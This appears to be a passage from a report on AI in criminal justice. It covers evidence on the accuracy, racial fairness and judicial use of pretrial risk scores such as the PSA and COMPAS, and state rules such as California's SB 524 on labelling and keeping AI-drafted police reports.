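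It is safer to read the 27.4% figure as the share of recommendations that depended on unproven charges than as the share that depended on false ones. Prosecutors often drop true charges as part of a plea bargain, so the figure probably includes some cases in which the police were right. The study may also miss some inflated charges, because it would count them as correct if the defendant pleaded guilty.

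Booking charges that did not hold led to an automatic "release not recommended" for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others. But the final recommendation became stricter about equally often in both groups, because more Black defendants already had one of the two strictest recommendations before anyone considered the charge.

Lum and colleagues suggest that someone from the defence could challenge weak charges before staff calculate the score. They concede this would be difficult, since the police report usually does not exist yet. Newer versions of the PSA treat the rules about charges as guidance for judges rather than a fixed step, although San Francisco still used the older version in 2020.

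Outside checks on these inputs can use very small samples. For a May 2026 report by San Francisco's budget analyst, the sheriff's office reviewed 22 PSAs, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) objected to the sample size. The objection is reasonable because even if reviewers found no mistakes in 22 PSAs, as many as one PSA in eight could still contain one.

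### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The driver's lawyer can show exactly how much the old shoplifting charge matters. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, could not show how much each factor mattered in his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. The parole board turned him down because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

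Rodríguez disputed the answer to question 19, which was about misconduct in prison. Without the formula he could not calculate how much difference the answer made, and he could not get it corrected. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) points out that such a mistake might have been too trivial to review.

He found a way to show that question 19 mattered. After many years in prison, he knew men with similar backgrounds who let him read their COMPAS results, and one man's answers matched his except on that question. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after a reassessment changed that one answer from yes to no. This is only one man's comparison, but such a large fall is hard to explain if the question was unimportant. Few defendants could make such a comparison in the day or two before a bail hearing.

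Experts disagree about how COMPAS calculates its risk scores. Albright describes it as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, whereas Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it, which found something close to simple addition. The company could settle the question by publishing the formula, but Wisconsin's highest court has allowed judges to use the scores without seeing it.

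### A correct record and a wrong prediction

A risk score can be wrong about a defendant even when his record is correct. Researchers usually measure how well a score ranks people. They pair a defendant who missed court or was rearrested with one who did neither, and count how often the first has the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, in which the figure ranged from 64% to 73%. The tools do better than chance, but they rank roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

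Someone then has to decide how much risk is too much. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from HRDAG, a non-profit that analyses human rights data, calls labels such as "high risk" policy decisions. Two counties might agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, but one might send the defendant home while the other keeps them in jail.

A judge can ignore a PSA score. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) reports that Louisiana no longer allows this discretion in some parole decisions. Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The parole board could not consider any of this because his "moderate" score made him ineligible for parole.

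### Counting arrests as crimes

The PSA is designed to predict new arrests rather than new crimes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* defines the outcome as any arrest during pretrial release, including a citation. If Robert Williams had been on pretrial release for another charge when the Detroit police arrested him over the stolen watches, that arrest would have counted as a failure, even though it was based on a false face-recognition match. Someone who committed a burglary while on release and was never caught would have counted as a success.

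The figures therefore depend partly on where police patrol. If officers often search people on one street and rarely on another, someone carrying drugs is more likely to be arrested on the first. San Francisco Superior Court reports a "safety rate" of 69.5% for 2025, the share of 7,946 pretrial cases with no new arrest. That rate would fall if officers made more arrests for minor offences, even if defendants behaved no differently.

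Testing a score against later arrests will not expose this problem, because the test contains the same distortion as the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in predictions of missed hearings, which the courts themselves record. But a public defender quoted by HRDAG complained that the tools "don't ask why someone might miss court", and the reason matters if a text reminder or a bus ticket would get the person there.

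### Why wrongful detention leaves no trace

In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) uses his case to explain why only lenient mistakes are visible. If White had committed a crime after the judge released him, everyone could have seen the mistake, but nobody can show that detaining him was a mistake. Judges who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be strict.

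Risk scores are hard to test because researchers only know what released defendants did, and released defendants are not a typical group. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to estimate what share of bail judges in one city did worse than an algorithm. The answer ranged from 0% to 98% when they assumed either that every detained person would have behaved well if released or that none would have.

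They could narrow this range because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges see similar defendants with low risk scores. The strict judge releases 70% of them, and 10% of those released miss court or get arrested. The lenient judge releases 85%, and 13% of those released do. If the trend continues in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see 16% miss court or get arrested.

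So among 100 defendants who come before the strict judge, about 16 would get into trouble if all were released. Seven of these are among the 70 people the judge released, which leaves nine among the 30 in jail. The other 21 people in jail would have stayed out of trouble. The method can count these people without identifying them, so it doesn't help a defendant who says he is one of them.

The result assumes that the line continues in the same direction. That assumption is fairly safe in the city studied, where many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far. It would be much weaker in a court where every judge is strict.

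### Race and COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have had a high COMPAS risk score. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races, and both claims can be true.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score who are rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
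| People with a low score who are rearrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Everyone who is rearrested | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| People not rearrested who had a high score | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The scores are equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that a given score carries the same chance of rearrest in either group. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high score. A designer could equalize these rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but a high score would then mean a different chance of rearrest in each group. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates and the predictions are imperfect, no score can meet both standards.

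The choice between them is moral and legal, and it depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to jail an individual may care most about harmless people who get high scores. The table also assumes that the rearrest rates of 40% and 30% accurately reflect reoffending. If the rates differ only because police watch group A more closely, even the equal calibration is misleading.

### The Dane County trial

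*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

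The PSA printout made almost no difference to how many people had to post bail. The judge released 74.4% of defendants on a signed promise with the printout and 74.8% without it. But the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, so the printout changed some individual decisions with little effect on the totals.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether those changes were improvements. They defined two mistakes a judge can make: demanding cash bail from someone who would not have been rearrested, and releasing on a promise someone who is then rearrested. The researchers can count only the second directly.

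Random assignment solves this problem. Some defendants would stay out of trouble if the judge released everyone on a promise. The judge releases some of them this way and imposes unnecessary bail on the rest. Because chance decided which cases got a printout, these defendants should make up about the same share of both groups. If the printout adds two percentage points to the share of defendants who are released on a promise and stay out of trouble, it must take two points off the share who face unnecessary bail. Researchers can measure the first share, so they can calculate the change in the second without knowing how many defendants face unnecessary bail.

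In 1,891 cases, they found no significant effect of the PSA on either mistake, including when they looked separately at men and women and at white and non-white defendants. In an earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues reported only suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the trial had no group in which the score decided. Researchers could see whether bail would have been unnecessary when the judge released someone despite a PSA recommendation of bail, but when the judge demanded bail despite a recommendation of release, they could not see what would have happened if the person had been released. They could therefore calculate only a range for the difference between the PSA and the judge.

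Even so, the range shows that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the score alone is less accurate than the judge. If unnecessary bail and a release that ends in rearrest are equally bad, the comparison for all defendants together is inconclusive, although the judge did better for non-white defendants. The judge is clearly better overall only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Many people would accept that ratio, but the trial cannot prove that it is right.

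They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too recommended more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could do now.

The trial measured cash bail, which is not the same as detention. Some defendants paid and went home, while others stayed in jail despite a signed promise because another authority wanted to hold them. The analysis covers one county and about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) had summarised a final report on the trial by January 2024. But Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present their results mainly to illustrate the method.

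### Judges who override the algorithm

Judges look worse in court records. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used its own risk score. The algorithm recommended detention for about one defendant in six and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

Some judges override a recommendation simply because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many would have got into trouble if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

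On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

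Courts cannot reliably limit overrides of the score to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who they are.

The setting may also have made the judges look worse than they would elsewhere. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing was held by video and took less than five minutes. A prosecutor was almost never present, and the public defender contributed very little. A judge who hears from a prepared defence lawyer might have better reasons to override. If the written report listed a dropped charge as pending, the driver would have had almost no chance to correct the error before the judge decided.

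### Following recommendations more often

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined how often judges followed recommendations to release defendants. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The most compliant judges released more than three times as many defendants as the least compliant.

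Defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate. If the defendants were similar to begin with, the stricter judges' extra detention did not measurably protect anyone. Anwar and colleagues conclude that strict judges could follow the recommendations more often without affecting public safety, and that this would shrink racial gaps in detention. This is a prediction that would be worth testing in a trial.

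A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 came close to such a test. Judges already knew whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. The new law recommended that they set no money bail for the low and moderate groups. Those groups made up 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail.

Albright compared defendants who received the new recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. The change in the law increased decisions to set no money bail by about 50%. The law also told judges to consider the risk levels, so part of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the cut-off.

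The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors and whom any judge would already have recognised as low risk.

Mistakes in the score are more serious when the recommendation has this much influence. In Kentucky's formula at the time, a pending case counted for 7 of the 24 possible points, and high risk began at 14. A dropped charge still listed as pending would therefore have moved a defendant with 7 other points from moderate to high risk, and the defendant would have lost the recommendation for release without bail.

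Albright also cites direct evidence that such mistakes change decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended range under sentencing guidelines. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. Sentencing guidelines differ from bail risk scores, but in both settings an official gives a judge a number that is supposed to follow from the defendant's record.

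### Experiments without judges

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using old cases in which the defendant was released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who asked ordinary people to predict what defendants would do. Those who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. Seeing the prediction reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

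In another experiment, participants changed their answers in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. Neither group had a judge's training or faced the blame that judges face if a defendant commits a crime. Albright argues that this blame is much of the reason recommendations affect judges.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and finds no evidence that judges generally rely on them too much. HRDAG, by contrast, says studies show that judges often do, especially when short of time. The overrides in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city fit the review better. Even if judges on average don't rely too much on the scores, a minority may almost always follow them, and a defendant who appears before one of those judges gets little protection from the others' independence.

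### Why the studies disagree

The Dane County trial found that the score alone would have been too harsh, while the mid-Atlantic study found that an algorithm would have done better than most judges. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things.

In Dane County, the PSA was used with a local table that recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants well by risk. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant to remove this difference in strictness, so their result is only about ranking. Dane County might have got better results by keeping the PSA and using a more lenient table.

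Differences between the judges probably matter too. The Dane County judge was already releasing three-quarters of defendants on a signed promise, so a score had less room to increase releases. In Kentucky, where judges had released only a third of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a lenient recommendation could change far more decisions.

The effect of risk scores in Kentucky is also disputed. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people in jail or prison. Albright found larger effects on whether judges set money bail. Someone who would have paid bail goes home either way, so a big change in bail decisions could produce a much smaller change in the number of people in jail.

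Both the trial and the court records show that merely giving judges a score does not make their decisions much better or more lenient. The state's recommendations on what to do with the score had larger effects, as did which judge the defendant happened to get.

### The case for scores

The best argument for scores is that judges are inconsistent, while a formula would at least treat two people with the same record the same way. A defendant's chance of release could depend more on whether his judge follows recommendations than on anything he has done. Anwar and colleagues could not explain half of the variation between judges by any characteristic they observed.

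Judges also misuse the facts they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and others in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk ones facing serious charges. In simulations, a machine learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Those reductions depend on courts following the model, which the other studies suggest they would not.

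A simple public score is also easier to check than a judge's reasoning. The driver's lawyer can point to the three points for a pending charge and ask the court to remove them, but no one can do this with a judge's vague feeling that the driver looks unreliable. If the PSA's points are wrong for a whole county, one good study can show the error for every defendant there.

### The case against them

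The points are easy to check, given enough time. The driver needs to see the printout before the judge decides, and somebody has to recognise the old shoplifting charge, prove that the prosecutor dropped it and recalculate the score. A defendant whose private lawyer has already ordered the court file is much more likely to get the score corrected than one who meets a public defender a few minutes before the decision.

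A score can also make a weak fact look stronger. A judge may be sceptical of a police officer who books someone on an exaggerated charge, but the same charge looks more objective once software has turned it into "release not recommended". Lum and colleagues warn that an officer could deliberately choose a more serious charge to get a stricter recommendation. They propose tracking how often each officer's charges fail, which would be a useful check even in courts that don't use scores.

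Recommendations can also be strict. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which releases fell by half after officials removed the tool's option to recommend release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing that option may not explain the whole fall. But if a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame for releasing people, a strict one could just as easily spare them from justifying detention.

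Public defenders know both the scores and the judges, and in a 2018 survey cited by HRDAG, more than 80% of them believed that the tools made racial disparities worse. Anwar and colleagues found that disparities shrank where judges followed recommendations to release, and most validation studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that scores predict about equally well across racial groups. The defenders may have been thinking of tools or courts that those studies did not cover. They also see individual clients whose records are wrong, and a study of average accuracy would not show how many of those errors were corrected in time.

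## Rules on disclosing and keeping AI drafts

A defence lawyer who does not know that AI software drafted a police report has no reason to ask for the draft, and asking is useless if the police did not keep it. In 2025 Utah became the first state to require police to disclose AI drafting. California's governor signed a broader bill, SB 524, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663.

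### What California requires

Every police agency in the state must have a policy on AI-assisted reports, even if it does not allow them. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued the day before the law took effect, bars officers from using AI to write reports and so sets out no procedure for AI reports.

The policy must require each AI-assisted report to name every AI program used and to state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The final text of the bill allows this label to appear either on every page or once in the body of the report. An earlier version required it on every page, and Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes the law that way.

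The label warns prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges that a report may contain AI errors, but it does not show them which passages to check. *SB 524* (2025), a briefing on the bill for senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, includes a more precise label. It attributes one indented paragraph to Google's Gemini, so readers know which sentences the software wrote.

The officer must also sign the report to verify that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. This is the only part of the law on the officer's own check, and it does not require the officer to play the recording. Arizona's state police have a stricter policy. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), troopers must compare the draft with the body-camera footage, and a supervisor must then review the report.

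The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the text produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the signed report. It does not have to keep the transcript, later versions or anything the officer typed in beforehand.

The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. A July 2025 version of the bill would also have required it to identify who changed the report, but legislators dropped that requirement. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the signed report to see what changed, but may not learn whether the officer or a supervisor made the changes. The section also does not require the agency to keep the recordings, so an old audit trail could refer to deleted footage.

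Companies that supply the software may not sell or share police data, or use it for their own purposes, except to fix faults, reduce bias and improve the system. This restriction mainly protects privacy. It does not help anyone find an error in the driver's report, though the exception could lead to better drafts later.

Section 13663 sets no penalty for breaking these rules. It does not require anyone to inspect police records, nor does it require judges to exclude an unlabelled report.

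### Other states

The research organisation CNA (2026) compared California's approach with those of Texas, Colorado and Utah. Texas and Colorado have broader rules on government AI that were not written for police reports. CNA emphasises Utah's rules on buying AI, but Utah also requires AI-assisted reports to carry a notice and their authors to certify that they have reviewed the text.

| State | Main requirements | Use to someone checking a police report |
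|---|---|---|
| California | Label, signature, first draft, audit trail, limits on vendors | Shows that police used AI and what it first wrote |
| Utah | Notice, author's certification, vendor accountability | Shows that police used AI |
| Texas | Public disclosure of AI systems; notice, human review and appeal for automated decisions | Little, unless a drafted report counts as an automated decision |
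| Colorado | Annual impact assessments; limits on uses such as predictive policing and face recognition | May reveal a tool's general weaknesses |

### What police departments do

Nobody appears to have published an audit of compliance with California's law. The available evidence is mostly about written policies. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is stricter than the law in requiring the label on every page. When the bill passed, the California Highway Patrol did not use AI for reports.

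Experience elsewhere suggests that policies may not be enough. Ferguson writes that police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, intentionally turned off the software's disclosure features. He also describes officers pasting Draft One's text into reports they presented as their own writing, which bypassed the label and the audit trail.

An auditor could look for missing AI disclosure labels by comparing signed reports with the usage records that Axon now provides to departments. If the records show that officers used 1,000 drafts in a month but only 700 signed reports carry the label, up to 300 reports may be missing it.

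The definition in California's law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. If an officer types a few notes into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and pastes the answer into a report, that use probably falls outside the definition. The law firm Aleshire & Wynder likewise advises in its publication *SB 524* that the law does not apply to every use of AI.

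That gap is serious because a chatbot may have much less information to work from than Draft One. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), a federal judge noted that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write a report from one short sentence and several images. The request came to light because the agent's body camera recorded it. A state law like California's would not have applied anyway, because the agent was a federal officer. A department can ban chatbots, as San Diego has, but it will struggle to enforce the ban unless it also controls the devices officers write on.

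### Two labelled reports in Arizona

In November 2026, AI labels affected two rulings in Maricopa County, Arizona. In the first case, a state trooper stopped a man for driving at about 100 miles per hour in Phoenix. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers and all six signs of intoxication in the roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that Truleo, an AI product, had helped generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations.

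Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, the judicial officer at the first hearing, said he could not tell whether AI had written the factual claims, so he could not find probable cause. He released the man, although prosecutors could still pursue the case. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that the man then missed a court date.

The second case involved a woman arrested in a domestic dispute and a report drafted with Draft One. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel rejected the felony charge mainly because the report described no specific threat and no movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how much the AI had contributed. The article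 presents the case as another refusal to find probable cause because of AI, which only partly matches these details.

These rulings do not bind other judges, but they show that a label can make a court more careful at the stage when the accused has the least help. Neither defendant had to find an error or pay an expert. However, Fenzel did not find an error in the trooper's report either, and if the trooper's account was accurate, the label led a court to release someone it had good grounds to hold. A judge with the same doubts could test the account by asking the officer to confirm the main facts under oath in their own words.

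The county attorney's office responded with suggested wording. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, revealed a 10 November email in which the office admitted to police agencies that it did not yet know what judges expected. In its template, the officer states that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

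This would be accurate for an officer who wrote an account and asked software to tidy it. Draft One writes the narrative from a transcript, so an officer who used it could hardly sign the statement truthfully. If every officer used the template, judges would lose the information Fenzel said he needed. A useful label would show whether the software worked from a recording, from dictation or from the officer's own text.

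### Whether the defence can get the draft

California requires police to keep the first draft but does not expressly give the defence access to it. Ferguson lists access to the audit logs among the unsettled questions. General disclosure rules partly resolve these questions of access.

*Brady* applies if the draft favours the accused. Suppose the software had correctly attributed "Forgot that was there" to the passenger and the officer had deleted the sentence. Prosecutors would have to disclose the draft even if only the police had seen it. But if the draft and the signed report both wrongly attribute those words to the driver, the draft seems to hurt the driver. A prosecutor could honestly decide that *Brady* does not apply, although the driver's lawyer would want to use the draft to show that the false admission came from the software.

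Rules on witness statements might help more, but they may not cover AI drafts. California prosecutors must disclose relevant statements by witnesses they plan to call, normally at least 30 days before trial. Under section 13663, an AI draft is not an officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrects the software's mistake, because the defence cannot easily present the correction as a change of story. It may also give prosecutors a reason to leave the draft out of their disclosure. The equivalent federal rule covers written statements that a witness has signed or otherwise adopted, and an officer has usually not adopted an unedited draft.

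In a state with no retention law, the draft may no longer exist. The Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that losing evidence that might have helped the accused does not violate due process unless police acted in bad faith. A defendant would find bad faith hard to prove if the department had left Axon's draft-retention setting off.

Prompts have even less protection. California's law does not require police to keep prompts like the officer's request to Copilot in *R v Gibson*, even when they use a tool the law covers.

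The closest precedents for ordering disclosure are probably the New Jersey rulings on face recognition, which entitled defendants to the name of the software, the edits to the picture and the results. A lawyer could similarly request the draft, transcript, typed notes, audit trail and recording. Defence offices could turn this request into a standard form, so that asking would take a few minutes even in a minor case, though reading the response would take longer.

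### Prosecutors who refuse AI drafts

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, avoids these questions by refusing AI-written narratives. Fair and Just Prosecution says it was the first American prosecutor's office to publicly announce such a refusal. The chief deputy, Daniel Clark, explained the decision in a memo to police in September 2024. GeekWire quotes him calling the report that wrongly mentioned an absent officer "otherwise excellent". The report's apparent quality is a good reason for concern, because readers are less likely to look for mistakes in a report that seems careful.

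Clark left open the possibility of accepting AI later. EFF (2024) quotes him as saying that his office did not fear new technology but was "not ready to accept" this one. Prosecutors also have a practical reason to worry about what officers sign. If an officer vouches for a false report, defence lawyers may raise it whenever that officer testifies, even in cases that did not involve AI.

Prosecutors who refuse AI-assisted police reports keep AI errors out of the case rather than improving anyone's ability to check for them. This is especially valuable to defendants whose lawyers have no time. Police also have little reason to draft a report with AI if prosecutors will reject it. But prosecutors depend on officers to admit using AI. In the blind test, police supervisors could not identify AI-assisted reports better than chance, and prosecutors may do no better. A refusal therefore works best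 alongside a requirement to label these reports.

Other prosecutors have taken milder positions. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, urged caution in September 2026, according to Jones (2026) in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Jones also reported that a small but growing number of departments use such tools. The Prosecutors Alliance of California supported SB 524, which allows police to use AI for reports under certain conditions.

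### Rules for lawyers' filings

American lawyers have a duty not to make false statements to a court, whether or not they use AI. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must check AI output, and that how much checking they need to do depends on the tool and the task.

Some judges also require certificates about AI use. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked any text it produced. The federal appeals court for the region proposed a similar rule later that year but dropped it in 2024 after many lawyers objected. A common objection to such rules is that they repeat a duty lawyers already have.

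A certificate could still have saved time in Nevada County, California. The deputy district attorney would have had to answer a direct question about AI when she filed her brief, instead of leaving the defence to argue about it for months. A certificate might not have prevented the errors, though, since she had verified one of the false briefs under penalty of perjury.

California's Senate passed SB 574, a bill on lawyers' use of AI, in early 2026, two weeks after the state supreme court acted in the Nevada County case. According to *California Courts Send Clear Message*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the bill as passed by the Senate would require lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material, correct invented content and remove biased content. It would also bar them from entering confidential client information into AI tools. These duties would strengthen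 the signer's check, but the firm does not list a labeling requirement among them, so the other side would not learn from them which briefs need extra care.

Courts could require the side that files a brief to attach a copy of every decision it cites, which would shift more of the work to that side. Nobody can attach a decision that doesn't exist, and the defence could search the attached copies for a quotation in seconds. A prosecutor would collect the decisions once, which may be easier than having every overstretched defender look them up. The rule would not catch every misleading description of a real decision.

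In England, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also expected the leaders of legal organisations to take practical steps to ensure this. The Crown Prosecution Service relies on the same check, which failed in the Romanian extradition case.

Rules about court filings would not have covered the false decision in the case of the 14-year-old boy, because it appeared in a prosecutor's internal reasons. The Crown Prosecution Service could extend its checks to charging decisions, since AI research can mislead a prosecutor long before anyone files a brief.

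### Cost and stigma

Police groups opposed California's bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) reproduces their reasons. The Peace Officers Research Association of California argued that keeping drafts and audit trails would be expensive and take officers away from other work. It also feared that an honest mistake in the records could look like falsification, and that the rules might cover spell-checkers.

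Cost is a weak argument against keeping AI drafts. The Senate analysis cites an estimate that statewide costs might exceed $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or around $250 each. Storage is cheap, since an 800-word draft takes up about five kilobytes and 100,000 of them would probably need less space than one 45-minute video. Fixing a disputed label or training officers could cost more, but the estimate would have to be many times too low before cost justified discarding drafts.

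The public defenders who sponsored the bill overstated their case when they replied that Draft One could already do everything the bill required with a change of settings. The product did not record who wrote what at the time, as EFF pointed out when the bill became law. Axon later added draft retention, which suggests that companies can meet such requirements quickly once a large market demands it.

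Legislators limited the law to tools that draft from recordings or dictation, in response to the objection that it would cover spell-checkers. That limit also excludes chatbots that draft reports from typed notes. A definition could address both problems by covering any software that writes new sentences for a report and exempting spelling and grammar checks.

Stigma is the most serious objection. The association predicted that labels would make courts doubt accurate reports, and Fenzel's first ruling suggests that this prediction was right. If judges treat every label as a reason for suspicion, departments that disclose AI use will lose cases while those that hide it will not. Officers could also turn to chatbots that leave no audit trail. Penalties for leaving out the label would reduce the incentive to hide AI use, and so would labels that distinguish light editing from a full draft.

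### The value of a label to a lawyer without time

Critics of disclosure rules argue that the label will become less useful as AI drafting spreads and more reports carry it. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 filed documents still contain a material error after the signers have checked them. If all 1,000 carry the label, it doesn't help a lawyer identify those 20.

If the first draft is kept, the lawyer can use software to compare it with the signed report in seconds and highlight every change. The comparison would show a helpful sentence that the officer removed, but it would not flag the driver's false admission, which is the same in both versions. Somebody has to play the recording to find that error, and the public defender with 52 minutes per client may not have time, even if the report is labeled as AI-drafted.

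Retained drafts could do more good if someone other than the driver's lawyer studied them. An auditor or researcher could compare thousands of drafts with the footage and discover, for example, that a tool often records polite listening as agreement. Defence lawyers who saw the results would know which phrases to check first. California's law preserves some of the material needed for this comparison but does not assign anyone to make it.

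### The case for a ban

The ACLU's Jay Stanley thinks police should not use language models to draft reports at all, and EFF has raised prohibition as an option. They are concerned that the report is too important, and the later checks too weak, for a machine to write the first version. The California committee's analysis gives an example from healthcare, in which an AI system described a patient with HIV as an "intravenous drug user" because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. An Oklahoma City detective had said that everything in AI police reports "was heard", but the healthcare error also came from a word the patient had actually said.

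*Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) adds that a company that sells police technology has an interest in how reports describe that technology, and could train its drafting software to leave out its products or make them look good. Axon, for example, makes both the Taser and the drafting software Draft One. If an officer uses a Taser on someone, Axon's software may write the first account of whether it worked properly. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that any report has been distorted. Researchers could look for distortion by comparing drafts with footage of Taser incidents.

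A ban would protect defendants without requiring anything from their lawyers. Police might lose little, since the Manchester trial found no significant time saving. The burden of proof arguably belongs with the companies and departments that want to use the software, because they can run the accuracy tests and defendants cannot.

The main argument against a ban is that officers' own reports contain errors too, and nobody has shown whether AI drafts contain more or fewer. If AI drafts are more accurate, a ban would harm the defendants it was meant to protect. A ban would also take away a tool that some officers value, including the officer with dyslexia in the Hertfordshire trial. And officers might evade a ban by using a chatbot, in which case their drafts would no longer leave a record.

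A temporary and narrower ban seems easier to defend. States could prohibit AI drafting from recordings whenever someone faces arrest or a criminal charge, until independent tests show that the signed reports are at least as accurate as ordinary ones. Officers could still dictate their own account and have software tidy it, as long as the department kept the dictation. A state could begin by requiring departments to keep Axon's default block on drafts for arrests.

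## Rules on testing AI evidence and risk scores in court

The driver's lawyer can learn from a label that AI was involved in the case, but the label does not settle whether a court should rely on the output or who has to show that it is right.

### The gap in the federal rules

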